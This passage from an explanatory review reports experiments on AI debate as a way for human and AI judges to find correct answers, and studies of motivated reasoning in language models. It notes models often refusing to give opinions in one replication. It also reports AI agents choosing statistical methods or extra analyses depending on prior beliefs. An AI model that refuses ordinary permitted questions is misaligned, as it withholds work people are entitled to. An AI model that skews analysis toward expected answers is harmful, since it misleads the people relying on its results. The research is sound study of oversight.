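| Debate, correct belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 60.4% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 37.5% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 21.9% |

In the debates, 19 people switched to the correct answer and 4 switched away from it. In the consultancies, people switched to and away from the correct answer about equally often, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

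People with mistaken general beliefs appeared to gain more from debate than people with correct ones, though neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself. Before reading, people with correct beliefs were right 42 percentage points more often. Debate narrowed this gap to 26 points, but most people with mistaken beliefs still chose the wrong answer.

The headline gain of 16 points is probably too high. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so its accuracy would probably have risen even if people had just guessed again. Carro and colleagues had two other groups read a debate and answer individually before discussing it. Accuracy rose by 11 points among the 127 people in one group and by 4 among the 105 in the other, and neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about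 48% to 59%, which is a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate.

#### Related questions and weighted votes

A debate might teach people the answer to one question without changing the mistaken belief behind it. To test this, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people one question before a debate and a related question afterwards. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the second question might be about an accident in 2000 involving a supersonic airliner. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second.

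Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because the second group did about as well as people tested on the question they had read about. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. The estimated difference between the two groups, from 15 points worse to 13 points better, was also too imprecise to distinguish full transfer from none.

Combining judges' answers gave the highest accuracy. After the debates, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and used their existing answers to work out how each group would have voted. When confident people's votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

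Much of the larger gain arises because a majority vote exaggerates its members' leaning, as it did with the pools of raters. Suppose a debate raises each judge's chance of being right from 45% to 60%. If three such judges err independently, their majority will be right 43% of the time before the debate and 65% afterwards, so a 15-point gain for each judge becomes a 22-point gain for the majority.

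When most members of a group held the mistaken general belief, the weighted vote was still right only 44% of the time after the debate. People who discussed the debate in small groups became more confident but no more accurate.

### Choosing an answer without rating the arguments

The judges in both experiments read arguments on both sides, much like the students who read mixed evidence on capital punishment. On average, their answers moved towards the truth whatever they had believed at first, which is further evidence against polarisation as a general rule. But neither experiment's main results include the judges' ratings of the arguments, and such ratings can stay low even when people change their answers.

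Judges could also have reached the same final choices by reading in very different ways. A judge who keeps a mistaken belief after a debate may have examined both sides fairly and found the false case better argued, looked for flaws only in the true case, or barely read either. Carro and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, which makes the last possibility less likely, but their measures cannot distinguish between the other two.

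Rahman and colleagues collected material that could help test for disconfirmation bias. Their judges wrote questions or comments in every round and explained their final decisions. Putting harder questions to the debater they disagreed with would be direct evidence of the bias. However, the researchers analysed how the AI systems had tried to persuade the judges, and found that the systems mostly cited conflicting evidence and seldom used emotional appeals.

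The topics also limit the conclusions. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics that require expert knowledge, because debate is meant for questions that judges cannot settle themselves. They also wanted to measure whether judges became more accurate, which is difficult with political questions because these often lack an agreed answer. But people hold stronger beliefs about politics, and few people's identities depend on questions such as whether anyone has built a supersonic aircraft. An experiment like this may therefore find less bias than one about abortion or gun control.

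### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Developers also use AI systems as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. Carro and colleagues tested several, most of them less capable than the debaters. Without any assigned belief, these judges usually knew the answers already, so debate could not improve their accuracy much. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and fell from 85% to 79% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%.

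To imitate people with different beliefs, the researchers prompted the models to believe a given general statement. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a correct belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a mistaken one. Neither change was statistically significant, but the shifts were larger when the final question was about a related subject. With a mistaken belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 17% to 6%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. GPT-4o improved whichever belief it had been given.

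The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 look like attitude polarisation, but a belief assigned by a prompt is different from one a person holds. A sceptic's view may be tied to years of reading, trusted sources and friendships, while the model has been told to answer as though it held the view and usually gives the correct answer otherwise. The prompt also told the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model balanced these two instructions.

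Rahman and colleagues found another reason for caution when they gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. The details did not make it judge debates more like those people. When the debaters also knew these details, GPT-4o's imitations of the judges were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. The imitations agreed with those people's verdicts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o without the details.

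### Looking for motivated reasoning in language models

If language models responded to motives as people do, researchers could use them to run cheap experiments on biased elaboration. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond this way by giving ten of them the materials from four political experiments. In one of the original experiments, people who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more.

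Pate and colleagues compared the average answers of people and models across the conditions of each experiment. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when both sets of averages rank the conditions in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The models often refused to give an opinion, which left only 22 of the 40 possible comparisons. Three of these showed a significant positive correlation, and the highest was 0.53.

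The models were also less consistent than people in how they used arguments. When people rated the arguments for a policy as stronger than those against it, they usually supported the policy too. This link was weaker in every model that gave enough answers.

These results suggest that models are poor substitutes for people in such experiments, but they do not show that models read arguments without bias. A warning about having to justify a party affiliation may have no effect on a model that has no party. Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles in one of the four experiments, and the answers still did not match people's. But they cite Dash and colleagues, who reported human-like motivated reasoning in models with assigned personas. The models Pate and colleagues tested were also fairly small or old. Many of the original conditions had few participants, so the human averages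 are uncertain.

A more promising approach is to measure the beliefs a model already has. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026), four AI agents first said which of several claims they thought more likely, such as whether alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination was more likely to cause throat cancer. Each agent then analysed invented data that Yang described in different ways, much as Kahan's team had put different labels on one table. The medical records were the same whether the prompt said the patients had drunk alcohol, been vaccinated or encountered an unnamed "exposure X".

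Across tasks on medicine, elections and military forecasting, the agents most often concluded that a claim was true when they had already considered it likely, and least often when they had considered it unlikely. Claims about unnamed things fell in between. Nobody had told the agents what to believe, so this is much better evidence about models' own beliefs than the experiments that assigned beliefs.

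These differences between descriptions are still not clear evidence of motivated reasoning, because a Bayesian's prior beliefs would also influence the conclusion. Yang therefore examined the agents' code and any available written reasoning. Some agents ran more analyses or chose different statistical methods depending on the description, most clearly in the medical task. Extra checking of a surprising result can be sensible, as Edwards and Smith argued about people. Choosing a method because it gives the expected answer is harder to defend, since it uses the same belief twice. The differences shrank but did not disappear when Yang specified more exactly what the agents should estimate and made it clearer that some of the medical data came from after the exposure.
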